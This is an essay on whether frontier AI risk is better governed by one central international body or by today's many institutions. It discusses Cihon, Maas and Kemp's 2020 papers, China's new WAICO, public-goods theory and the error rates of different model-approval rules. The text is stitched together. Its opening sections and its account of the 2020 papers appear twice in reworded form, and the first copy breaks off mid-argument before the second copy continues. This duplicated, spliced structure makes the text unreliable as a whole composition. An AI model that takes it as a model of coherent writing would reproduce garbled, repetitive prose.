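# Centralized or Fragmented Institutions for Governing Frontier AI Risk

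## What is being decided, and which institutions exist

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the chance that these systems cause very large harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Governments, scholars and AI companies disagree about which international institutions should deal with that risk. Some want a single body with the main authority over it. Others want to keep or improve the current arrangement, in which many bodies deal with the risk and none has authority over the others.

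The case for any international institution starts from harms that cross borders. Suppose a company in country A trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. A criminal group in country B gets hold of the model and uses it to write a program that shuts down hospitals in countries C, D and E, which all run the same software. Even if country C has an excellent AI law, it had no say over how the company tested the model, and its police cannot arrest anyone in B.

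Individual countries can handle much of AI policy themselves. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants in one country, that country's courts can deal with it. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the international lawyer Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that existing human rights norms and product liability law cover most such cases, provided that states apply them to AI. He sees the gap at the global level as the lack of red lines, particularly for AI that could escape human control.

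### A scale with three dimensions

Two 2020 papers by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp framed the academic debate. The earlier one, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, calls an issue centralized when a single umbrella body has authority over its governance, and fragmented when a patchwork of organizations works on it with different scopes, different members and often different rules. These are two ends of a scale. Without a world government, there will always be some fragmentation, so the useful question is how much.

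The scale runs together three things that can come apart:

- the number of bodies;
- the overlap of their mandates;
- the presence of a hierarchy, meaning that some body can settle conflicts among the others.

The International Maritime Organization deals with ships and the International Civil Aviation Organization with aircraft, so the two transport bodies rarely get in each other's way. Even ten bodies with heavily overlapping mandates could work almost like one if an eleventh had the authority to overrule them. A regime complex is usually defined as a set of overlapping, non-hierarchical institutions that govern the same issue, but Chesterman notes that later writers have disputed whether the lack of hierarchy belongs in the definition.

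Cihon and his co-authors use trade and the environment as examples. Trade is near the centralized end. One body, the World Trade Organization (WTO), holds the general rules, although regional and bilateral agreements overlap with it. Its common principles, such as the duty to treat all members equally, are binding across the whole field. Environmental policy is near the fragmented end on all three dimensions. It has hundreds of agreements, many of them overlapping, and when two conflict, neither has to defer to the UN Environment Programme.

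We can infer little about a regime's strength from its place on this scale. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) treats centralization as one design choice among several, separate from how strictly a regime monitors and enforces its rules and from how easily it adapts. For example, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018), one of the earliest proposals for a central body, called for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would serve as a forum for discussion and help set standards but have very little enforcement power.

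### The bodies that exist at the end of 2026

AI governance today looks fragmented, much more like environmental governance than trade governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a 2026 draft by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites an inventory of more than a hundred AI governance institutions. The inventory shows that these institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and divide work among themselves only weakly. Johannes Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* also reports that no central regulatory institution has emerged.

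In June 2026, Guey and colleagues also classified fifteen of the most prominent instruments by the condition each sets for joining. The table below covers the main ones. It describes who may join using that classification, except for China's new organization, whose founding treaty came a month later.

| Body | Membership | Function | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Dialogue open to all states; panel of experts | Scientific assessment; discussion among governments | Non-binding |
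| AI summit series (since Bletchley Park, 2023) | A club of states that varies with the host | Political declarations | Non-binding |
| Network of AI safety institutes | State-backed technical bodies of like-minded governments | Shared methods for testing advanced models | None; technical cooperation |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven rich democracies | Code of conduct for AI developers | Voluntary |
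| OECD AI Principles | OECD members and other adherents | Common principles for policy | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Mainly European states, with some outsiders | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify |
| EU AI Act | EU member states | Rules for AI on the EU market, including general-purpose models | Binding law |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Any state; 38 signatories by November 2026 | Capacity building, industrial cooperation, support for UN work | Founding treaty; ratification under way |

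No institution in the table combines worldwide membership, binding duties and a mandate over frontier systems. The EU AI Act comes closest to binding rules on frontier models, but it is the law of only one region. The bodies open to every state have the fewest binding rules to enforce. Participation is also very uneven. In a 2024 UN count cited by Chesterman, only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives, and a hundred states were party to none.

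The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of these institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The agreement provides for a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows standardization in China. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China had become the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve the agreement. On 18 November, Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that the Russian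 government had accepted it.

It is unclear whether the treaty is in force yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it. The members have already held a first summit in Beijing, which Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes.

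Despite its name, WAICO is not a central body in the sense defined above. SESEC's list of 37 members contains no G7 state. *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, from UA.News, reports that China's ambassador in Washington has publicly urged the United States to join. None of the three work priorities that SESEC describes is a limit on frontier systems. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of competitive regime creation, in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build a new one to contest the rules. If they are right, WAICO has made the field more fragmented. China would dispute this, and can cite the organization's stated aim of supporting the UN.

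### The two papers of 2020

A diplomatic failure prompted the papers by Cihon, Maas and Kemp. Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The United States vetoed it, and after its rejection at the G7 in 2019 the talks moved to the OECD. By then people were arguing for and against new AI bodies, but nobody had systematically used the history of multilateral institutions to inform that debate. Cihon, Maas and Kemp presented their attempt at a conference in February 2020. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a second version published that December (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), applies the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence.

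They argue by analogy. For each of six considerations that scholars of international institutions already discuss, they find episodes in environmental, trade and security regimes in which it mattered, and ask whether AI shares the features that drove the result. They weigh centralization in the abstract, without specifying what a central AI body would look like. Two of the considerations favour centralization, two count against it and two depend on the design.

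Political power is one argument for centralization. The WTO is so strong that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Under fragmented regimes, one treaty can undermine another for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No body had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties, and the conflict lasted until states amended the protocol at Kigali. The WTO example only partly supports centralization. It shows that a central body has power, but an environmentalist would object to negotiators leaving trade measures out of a climate treaty because of that power.

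Efficiency and participation both favor having fewer institutions. Each additional one requires more travel, more reporting and another secretariat, which burdens poor states and civil society groups most. AI institutions must also all hire from the same small pool of machine learning experts.

The paper cites slowness and brittleness as drawbacks of centralization. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26% under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the WTO. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Both rounds took place under GATT, so the comparison shows that large negotiations are slower than small ones, but not that one body is slower than many.

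Brittleness is the danger that an institution fails or becomes outdated after its founding. Under a centralized system, lobbyists need to influence only one body, and the World Health Organization was accused of undue corporate influence during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Old mandates are also hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform itself in the 1990s. If a central body failed, it could discredit better proposals that came later, whereas a fragmented system fails in this way only if all its parts fail together. According to the paper, much of this depends on how the institution is designed. Sunset clauses, scheduled renegotiation and a modular structure can all keep a central body flexible.

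The other consideration against centralization is that the more demanding a treaty's rules are, the harder it is to get many states to join. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for few legal obligations so that a US president could join without the Senate, but the United States later left. The problem is severe for AI because the states that lead in the technology are among those most averse to global rules. If there were several smaller agreements, these states might at least sign some of them.

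Forum shopping, in which a state or company chooses the venue that suits it best, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries, and got the rules they wanted. Campaigners against landmines abandoned a stalled UN forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons. The authors find that who gains from a change of venue usually depends on power, and they leave open whether forum shopping would improve AI governance on the whole.

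Whether centralization improves policy coordination is also undecided. A central body gives states a focal point and prevents conflicting mandates. But separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. In trade, for example, the GATT and many regional and sectoral treaties eventually coalesced into the WTO, though this took decades. Defenders of polycentric governance (many decision centres that act independently but take account of one another) also expect more experiment and learning from separate bodies. The paper also expresses doubt that a free market of institutions would work well for AI, because a few great powers dominate the choice of forum and the supply of computing power is highly concentrated.

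High-level machine intelligence, by a definition borrowed from other work, means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The February paper already indicates several reasons for a central body to govern it. It is one of a handful of high-stakes issues that such a body could take on without attempting to govern all of AI. No existing international law clearly covers it. Delay through forum shopping would be especially harmful, because rules may have to be in place in time. But such machines could also change the risks so quickly that an institution with an older, narrower mandate would no longer fit them. This sharpens the dilemma, because the strongest reasons to set up a capable body early are also reasons to fear that its founders will write the wrong mandate.

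The papers end with two recommendations. The first is that design matters more than the choice of structure. A well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one may be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The second is to monitor the fragmented system, which the authors expected to persist. They propose asking whether the principles and outputs of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies are taking steps to complement each other, and whether the system is organizing itself to fill gaps. Surveys of practitioners, network analysis and automated comparison of texts would supply the data, and the OECD or a UN coordinating board could review it regularly. This is sensible, but the February paper leaves out the hard part, which is how much conflict, or how large a gap, should change the verdict from watching to centralizing.

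I think the most serious worry about the method, which the paper itself raises, is that the problem may be geopolitical and not structural at all.

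## What is being decided, and which institutions exist

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the chance that these systems cause very large harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Governments, scholars and AI companies disagree about which international institutions should deal with that risk. Some want a single body to have the main authority over it. Others prefer to keep or improve the current arrangement, in which many bodies deal with the risk and none has authority over the others.

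The case for any international institution starts from harms that cross borders. Suppose a company in country A trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. A criminal group in country B gets hold of the model, and a program written by the model shuts down hospitals that use the same software in countries C, D and E. Even if country C has an excellent AI law, it had no say over how the company tested the model, and its police cannot arrest anyone in B.

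Individual countries can handle much of AI policy themselves. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants in country C, the courts there can deal with it. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the international lawyer Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that states can handle bias and ordinary product safety by applying their existing human rights norms and liability laws. He sees the global gap as a lack of red lines, particularly for AI that could escape human control.

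### A scale with three dimensions

Two 2020 papers by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford, Copenhagen and Cambridge, framed the academic debate. The earlier one, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, calls an issue centralized when its governance lies under the authority of a single umbrella body, and fragmented when it is handled by a patchwork of organizations that differ in scope, membership and often rules. These are two ends of a scale. Without a world government there will always be some fragmentation, so the useful question is how much.

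The scale combines three things that can vary independently: the number of bodies, how much their mandates overlap, and whether there is a hierarchy, meaning that some body can settle conflicts among the others. The International Maritime Organization deals with ships and the International Civil Aviation Organization with aircraft, so both govern transport, but their mandates barely overlap. Ten bodies with heavily overlapping mandates could work almost like one if an eleventh had the authority to overrule them. A regime complex is usually defined as a set of overlapping, non-hierarchical institutions that govern the same issue, but Chesterman notes a later dispute over whether the lack of hierarchy belongs in the definition.

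Cihon and his co-authors use trade and the environment as examples. Trade is near the centralized end. The World Trade Organization (WTO) holds the general rules, although regional and bilateral agreements remain and overlap with it. Its common principles, such as the duty to treat all members equally, apply across the field. Environmental policy is near the fragmented end on all three dimensions. It has hundreds of agreements, many of which overlap, and when two conflict, neither is subordinate to the UN Environment Programme.

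A regime's place on this scale is a poor guide to its strength. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) treats centralization as one design choice among several, separate from how strictly a regime monitors and enforces its rules and how easily it adapts. As an early example, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018) proposed a new central body, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization, that would host discussions and help set standards but have very little power to enforce them.

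### The bodies that exist at the end of 2026

AI governance today looks much more like environmental governance than trade governance. In their draft *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cite an inventory of more than a hundred AI governance institutions. Its compilers found that these institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and have only a weak division of labour. Johannes Geith likewise reports in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* that no central regulatory institution has emerged.

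In June 2026, Guey and colleagues also coded fifteen of the most prominent instruments by their conditions for joining. The table below covers the main ones, and its descriptions of who may join draw on that coding, except for China's new organization, whose founding treaty came a month later.

| Body | Membership | Function | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Dialogue open to all states; panel of experts | Scientific assessment; discussion among governments | Non-binding |
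| AI summit series (since Bletchley Park, 2023) | A club of states that varies with the host | Political declarations | Non-binding |
| Network of AI safety institutes | State-backed technical bodies of like-minded governments | Shared methods for testing advanced models | None; technical cooperation |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven rich democracies | Code of conduct for AI developers | Voluntary |
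| OECD AI Principles | OECD members and other adherents | Common principles for policy | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Mainly European states, with some outsiders | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify |
| EU AI Act | EU member states | Rules for AI on the EU market, including general-purpose models | Binding law |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Any state; 38 signatories by November 2026 | Capacity building, industrial cooperation, support for UN work | Founding treaty; ratification under way |

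Nothing in the table combines worldwide membership, binding duties and a mandate over frontier systems. The EU AI Act comes closest to binding rules on frontier models, but it is the law of only one region. Participation is also very uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count in which only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none.

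WAICO is the newest of these institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The agreement provides for a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government approved the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

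It is unclear whether the treaty is in force yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree that accepted it. The members have already held a first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

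Despite having "World" in its name, WAICO does not hold the main authority over AI, and it may never do so. SESEC's list of 37 members includes no G7 state, though China's ambassador in Washington has publicly urged the United States to join (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). None of the three work priorities SESEC lists is a limit on frontier systems. Guey and colleagues read WAICO as a case of competitive regime creation, in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build a new one to contest the rules. If they are right, WAICO has made AI governance more fragmented, though China can reply that one of the three priorities is to support the UN.

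### The two papers of 2020

A diplomatic failure prompted the papers by Cihon, Maas and Kemp. Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The United States vetoed it, and after its rejection at the G7 in 2019 the talks moved to the OECD. By then people were arguing for and against new AI bodies, but according to Cihon, Maas and Kemp, nobody had asked what could be learned from the history of multilateral institutions. They presented an answer at a conference in February 2020. *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), a second version published that December, applies the same trade-offs to the case of high-level machine intelligence.

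They reason by analogy, using six considerations that scholars of international institutions already discuss. For each one, they find episodes in environmental, trade and security regimes in which it mattered, and ask how it would play out for AI. They weigh centralization in the abstract, without specifying what a central AI body would look like. Two of the considerations favour centralization, two count against it and two depend on the design of the institution.

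One argument for a centralized institution is its political power. The WTO is so strong that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Fragmented regimes, by contrast, can work against themselves for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting gases, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. No authority stood above the ozone and climate treaties to resolve the conflict, and it lasted until states amended the protocol at Kigali. The WTO example shows that a central body has power, but it is a little awkward as an argument for centralization, because an environmentalist would see the avoidance of trade measures as a drawback.

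Efficiency and participation both favor centralization. Each additional body requires more travel, more reporting and another secretariat, and this burden is heaviest for poor states and civil society groups. In AI, each body must also hire from the same small pool of machine learning experts.

The paper lists slowness and brittleness as drawbacks of centralization. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26% under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the WTO. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Both rounds took place under GATT, so the comparison suggests that large negotiations are slower than small ones, but it gives no evidence that one body is slower than many.

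Brittleness is the danger that an institution breaks down or becomes outdated after its founding. A single body gives lobbyists a single target, and the paper cites undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Old mandates are also hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform itself in the 1990s. If a prominent central body failed, it could discredit better proposals made later, whereas a fragmented system fails in this way only if all its parts fail together. The paper concedes that much of this depends on drafting, because sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and a modular structure can all keep a central body flexible.

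The other consideration against centralization is the trade-off between breadth and depth. It is hard for a treaty to have both many members and demanding rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew anyway. The problem is severe for AI because the states that lead in the technology may be the ones most averse to global rules. If there were several smaller agreements instead, these states might at least sign some of them.

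Forum shopping, in which a state or company chooses the venue that suits it best, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved the question of intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries, and got their way. Campaigners against landmines took their issue out of a slow UN forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons. The authors find that success usually depends on power, and they leave open whether forum shopping would improve AI governance on the whole.

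Policy coordination could also favour either centralized or fragmented institutions. A central body gives states a focal point and reduces conflicts between mandates. But separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves, and defenders of polycentric governance (many decision centres that act independently but take account of one another) expect them to produce more experimentation and learning. In trade, for example, the GATT and many regional and sectoral treaties eventually coalesced into the WTO, though this took decades. The authors are also unsure that a free market of institutions would work well for AI, because great powers dominate the choice of forum and few suppliers control the computing power.

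High-level machine intelligence, in a definition borrowed from other work, means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The February paper already indicates three reasons to govern it through a central body. It is one of a handful of high-stakes issues that such a body could take on without attempting to govern all of AI, no existing international law clearly covers it, and forum shopping could delay rules that have to arrive in time. But such machines could also change the risks so quickly that an institution with an older, narrower mandate would no longer fit them. The dilemma is therefore sharper in this case, because the urgency that makes an early institution attractive also makes it likely that the founders will write the wrong mandate.

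The papers end with two recommendations. The first is to focus more on how institutions are designed than on whether they are centralized. A well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one may be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The second is to monitor the fragmented system, which the authors expected to persist, to see whether the principles and outputs of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies take steps to complement each other, and whether the system organizes itself to fill gaps. Surveys of practitioners, network analysis and automated comparison of texts would supply the data, and the OECD or a UN coordinating board could review it regularly. This is sensible, but the February paper omits the hard part, which is deciding how much conflict, or how large a gap, should prompt a move from monitoring to centralizing.

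The paper itself raises a more serious doubt, which is that the problem may be geopolitical and not structural. The United States expressly supported the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and these institutions may simply have formalized power that already existed. If so, the strength of the WTO is poor evidence of what a central AI body could do without such backing.

### Maas's restatement of the question

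Maas returned to the subject five years later in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book of more than 600 pages. While the earlier papers ask whether states should centralize, the book starts from the many institutions that already exist and asks how the whole set changes and how people might steer it.

Maas describes three kinds of change. First, AI changes society, and he wants regulators to start from those social changes rather than from the software. Chesterman reads him as sceptical of bans on particular AI techniques and as preferring to focus on capabilities. This matters for institutional design because a body whose mandate names a technique has the wrong mandate once developers abandon that technique. Second, AI changes international law by opening gaps, automating some legal practices and eroding some regimes, though it might also help to monitor compliance with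 arms control. Third, the institutions change one another as they multiply.

*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) describes five steps that Maas proposes for this last kind of change. An analyst examines the origins and political viability of a new regime, maps the existing institutions, tracks whether they are moving apart or closer together, assesses the consequences for effectiveness and legitimacy, and only then designs ways to improve the whole. The 2020 papers recommended monitoring as an interim measure, but here it is a permanent part of the process.

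Rayón-Viña places Maas among the defenders of plural institutions, who argue that these adapt better to fast technological change. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas makes the more modest claim that a regime can count as governance, and can work, without being a centralized, worldwide and comprehensive treaty. That is hard to deny, but whether plural institutions adapt better is an empirical question, and a supporter of centralization could reply that a modular central body of the kind imagined in 2020 would adapt just as well.

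Both reviewers fault the book for saying too little about power. Rayón-Viña asks what incentive actors who profit from speed and opacity would have to accept restraint. Chesterman, who worked as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" in the text and finds no account of who "we" are. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States have tools to influence them, such as export controls on advanced chips, but use them inconsistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed controls on the weights (the numerical parameters that make a trained model work) of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. The reviewers' objection applies at least as strongly to a central body, which would need steady support from the same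 governments.

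## When one gap defeats the whole system and when it does not

Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed centralization for AI governance as a whole, but the case for centralization is stronger for some tasks than for others. If a country funds no safety research, its companies can still use what researchers elsewhere discover. If the same country lets a company publish a model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus, strict rules in other countries do much less good. Economists who study public goods distinguish between these kinds of tasks.

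### How contributions combine

A public good, such as a stable climate, is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop anyone else from enjoying. Countries usually supply too little of such goods, because each can enjoy what the others provide. The size of the shortage depends partly on how the countries' efforts combine. Suppose n countries make efforts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let X be the amount of the good that they all enjoy.

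- For a weakest-link good, X is the smallest of the efforts. A disease survives as long as one country harbours it.
- For an aggregate-effort good, X is the sum. The climate responds to total emissions, wherever they come from.
- For a best-effort good, X is the largest. Once one country has worked out how to make a polio vaccine, others can use the knowledge.

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter on each kind. In a review of the book, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objects that Barrett stretches the framework too far when he applies it to human rights and genetic enhancement, where people disagree about what counts as a benefit. AI raises the same problem, since one government may want a surveillance system that another considers dangerous. The classification works best for harms that almost every government wants to avoid.

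One gap is enough to ruin a weakest-link good, but such goods do not necessarily need an authority that can compel every country. In theory, countries should free-ride least on weakest-link goods, because a country that slacks reduces the benefit to itself as well as to others. They should free-ride most on best-effort goods, because each can wait for another to provide them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them.

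The eradication of smallpox shows how a weakest-link good can be supplied without compulsion. Barrett examines it in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Every country had to eliminate the disease at the same time, but the last country to do so could then stop vaccinating, so it gained by joining in. Barrett concludes that coordination should have been enough, except that some poor countries could not afford their part. Foreign assistance of about $100 million gave the world about $1.35 billion a year in savings and other benefits. Even so, the programme nearly failed. Barrett also doubts that a treaty is the right tool for weakest-link goods, because they need every country to take part and a treaty binds only those that join.

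Countries mainly need to coordinate if the last country outside an agreement would do better by joining. If it would do better by staying out, they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each wants the others to show restraint while it does not, and the agreement needs enforcement.

### Containment, reporting, research and standards

| Task | Kind of good | Effect if one country does nothing |
|---|---|---|
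| Containing dangerous systems | Weakest-link, among countries able to build or host them | All the others stay exposed |
| Reporting incidents | Depends on who can observe the incident | Small if others can observe it; severe if they cannot |
| Safety research | Best-effort, if the results spread | Others can still make the discovery |
| Common technical standards | Coordination | The country itself loses most |

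Containment is the closest of the four to a pure weakest-link good, though it is not quite one. Only countries that have a developer able to build such a system, or a copy of one, count as links, though their number will grow as costs fall. Countries can also reduce the harm by repairing vulnerable software or stockpiling vaccines. Barrett expects them to rely too much on this kind of defence against bioterrorism, because each country receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention and cannot count on the others to stop an attack.

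On the holdout test, containment looks harder than eradicating smallpox. A country that lets its companies release a risky model keeps the revenue but bears only part of the danger. But a government that feared losing control of the system would have reason to hold it back whatever its rivals did. GCSP's July 2026 commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes the major powers as beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. That would help, but governments that agree a system is dangerous may still each want to have it first.

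The category that incident reporting falls into depends on who can observe the incident. When a model used in fifty countries has a flaw, one report can warn everybody, so reporting is a best-effort good. But if an incident happens inside a laboratory that only one government can inspect, nobody else learns of it unless that government reports it. Barrett gives the example of SARS, a respiratory disease. Chinese authorities concealed the outbreak, so other countries could not defend themselves in time. China broke no reporting duty, because the International Health Regulations then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A central reporting body would have had the same problem if its list of reportable incidents had been equally out of date.

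For safety research, Barrett offers a test of whether countries need to pool their money. If the country that benefits most from a project would gain more than the project costs, it will probably pay for all or nearly all of it. If the cost is greater than that country's benefit but smaller than the benefit to all countries together, they must share the cost, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes something similar for AI, an international Safety Project with exceptional computing power and access to models, partly because safety research may otherwise lack funds.

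The best effort benefits everyone only if its results spread. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety work also makes systems more capable, so countries may keep it secret to protect a technological lead. A central laboratory could fund such work, but its members would still have to agree on who may see the results.

Common standards work differently, because a country usually wants to do what its neighbours do. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to match Spain, and nobody had to force it. A shared format for describing AI incidents would work in much the same way. A central forum can still help countries choose a good standard, since a poor one can persist once everybody has adopted it. But a standard that requires months of expensive testing before release limits behaviour, and a country can gain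 by ignoring it, so it should be classed as containment.

### Who may approve a model

Containment depends on somebody deciding correctly which systems are too dangerous. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, study organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision makers can approve a project, so the second may accept what the first rejected. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every level. Five governments that can each veto a model form a hierarchy in this sense, even though none of them outranks the others.

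Suppose five authorities independently assess a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If one approval is enough, the model stays off the market only if all five refuse, so it reaches the market with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five must approve, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. With a single authority that has the same error rate, it is 10%.

Now suppose the model is safe and each authority wrongly refuses it with probability 0.1. The ranking of the rules reverses. If one approval is enough, the model is blocked only when all five authorities refuse it, which happens 0.001% of the time. If all five must approve, a single refusal blocks it, and the chance of at least one refusal is 41%. The table also shows the rules in between.

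| Rule | Dangerous model gets out | Safe model stays out |
|---|---|---|
| One approval of five is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two approvals needed | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three approvals needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four approvals needed | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |

How good does a single body have to be? Let c be its chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and p the chance for each of the five separate authorities. If any one of their approvals is enough, the single body does better whenever

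c < 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

For p = 0.1, the single body lets out fewer dangerous models than the five national authorities as long as its error rate is below 41%, just over four times that of each authority. This is a strong argument for centralization, but it counts only the error of approving dangerous models. To match the five on safe models, the single body would have to wrongly refuse no more than 0.001% of them, which no real institution will achieve.

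The choice therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which one is dangerous, and every error rate is 0.1. Replacing five bodies that can each approve a release with a single body prevents 0.31 dangerous releases on average and adds 9.9 wrongful refusals. This is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does at least 32 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A model that could help someone start a pandemic easily meets that threshold, but one that gives bad tax advice probably does not. Moving from a single body to five that can each veto a release is worthwhile only above a ratio of about 306.

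The middle rows of the table have lower error rates than a single body in both columns. With three approvals needed, for instance, both errors fall from 10% to 0.9%. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) examines how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each extra evaluation costs money. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient. For AI, this favours separate assessments followed by a joint decision, but that decision has to bind every authority. If an outvoted authority can approve the model anyway, a single approval is enough, as in the first row of the table.

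### The unilateralist's curse

Philosophers have reached the conclusion in the first row by a different argument. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who can each take some action alone. All care only about the common good, but each misjudges the action's value by a random amount. The action goes ahead if the most optimistic agent favours it, and the most optimistic of many agents is likely to overestimate its value, so the group acts too often. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one landowner did, thinking a few could do little harm.

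Let V* be the true value of the action and F the cumulative distribution of the errors. One agent wrongly favours a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the same approval formula, but p now depends on how harmful the action is. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p = 0.1 corresponds to a V* of about −1.3. At V* = −3, p falls to 0.13%, and the chance that at least one of five authorities approves is below 1%.

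So the curse is worst for borderline cases, and separate authorities would rarely approve an obviously catastrophic AI system. But what counts as borderline depends on the size of the harm relative to the assessors' error. If tests for dangerous abilities are poor, even a very harmful system can look borderline.

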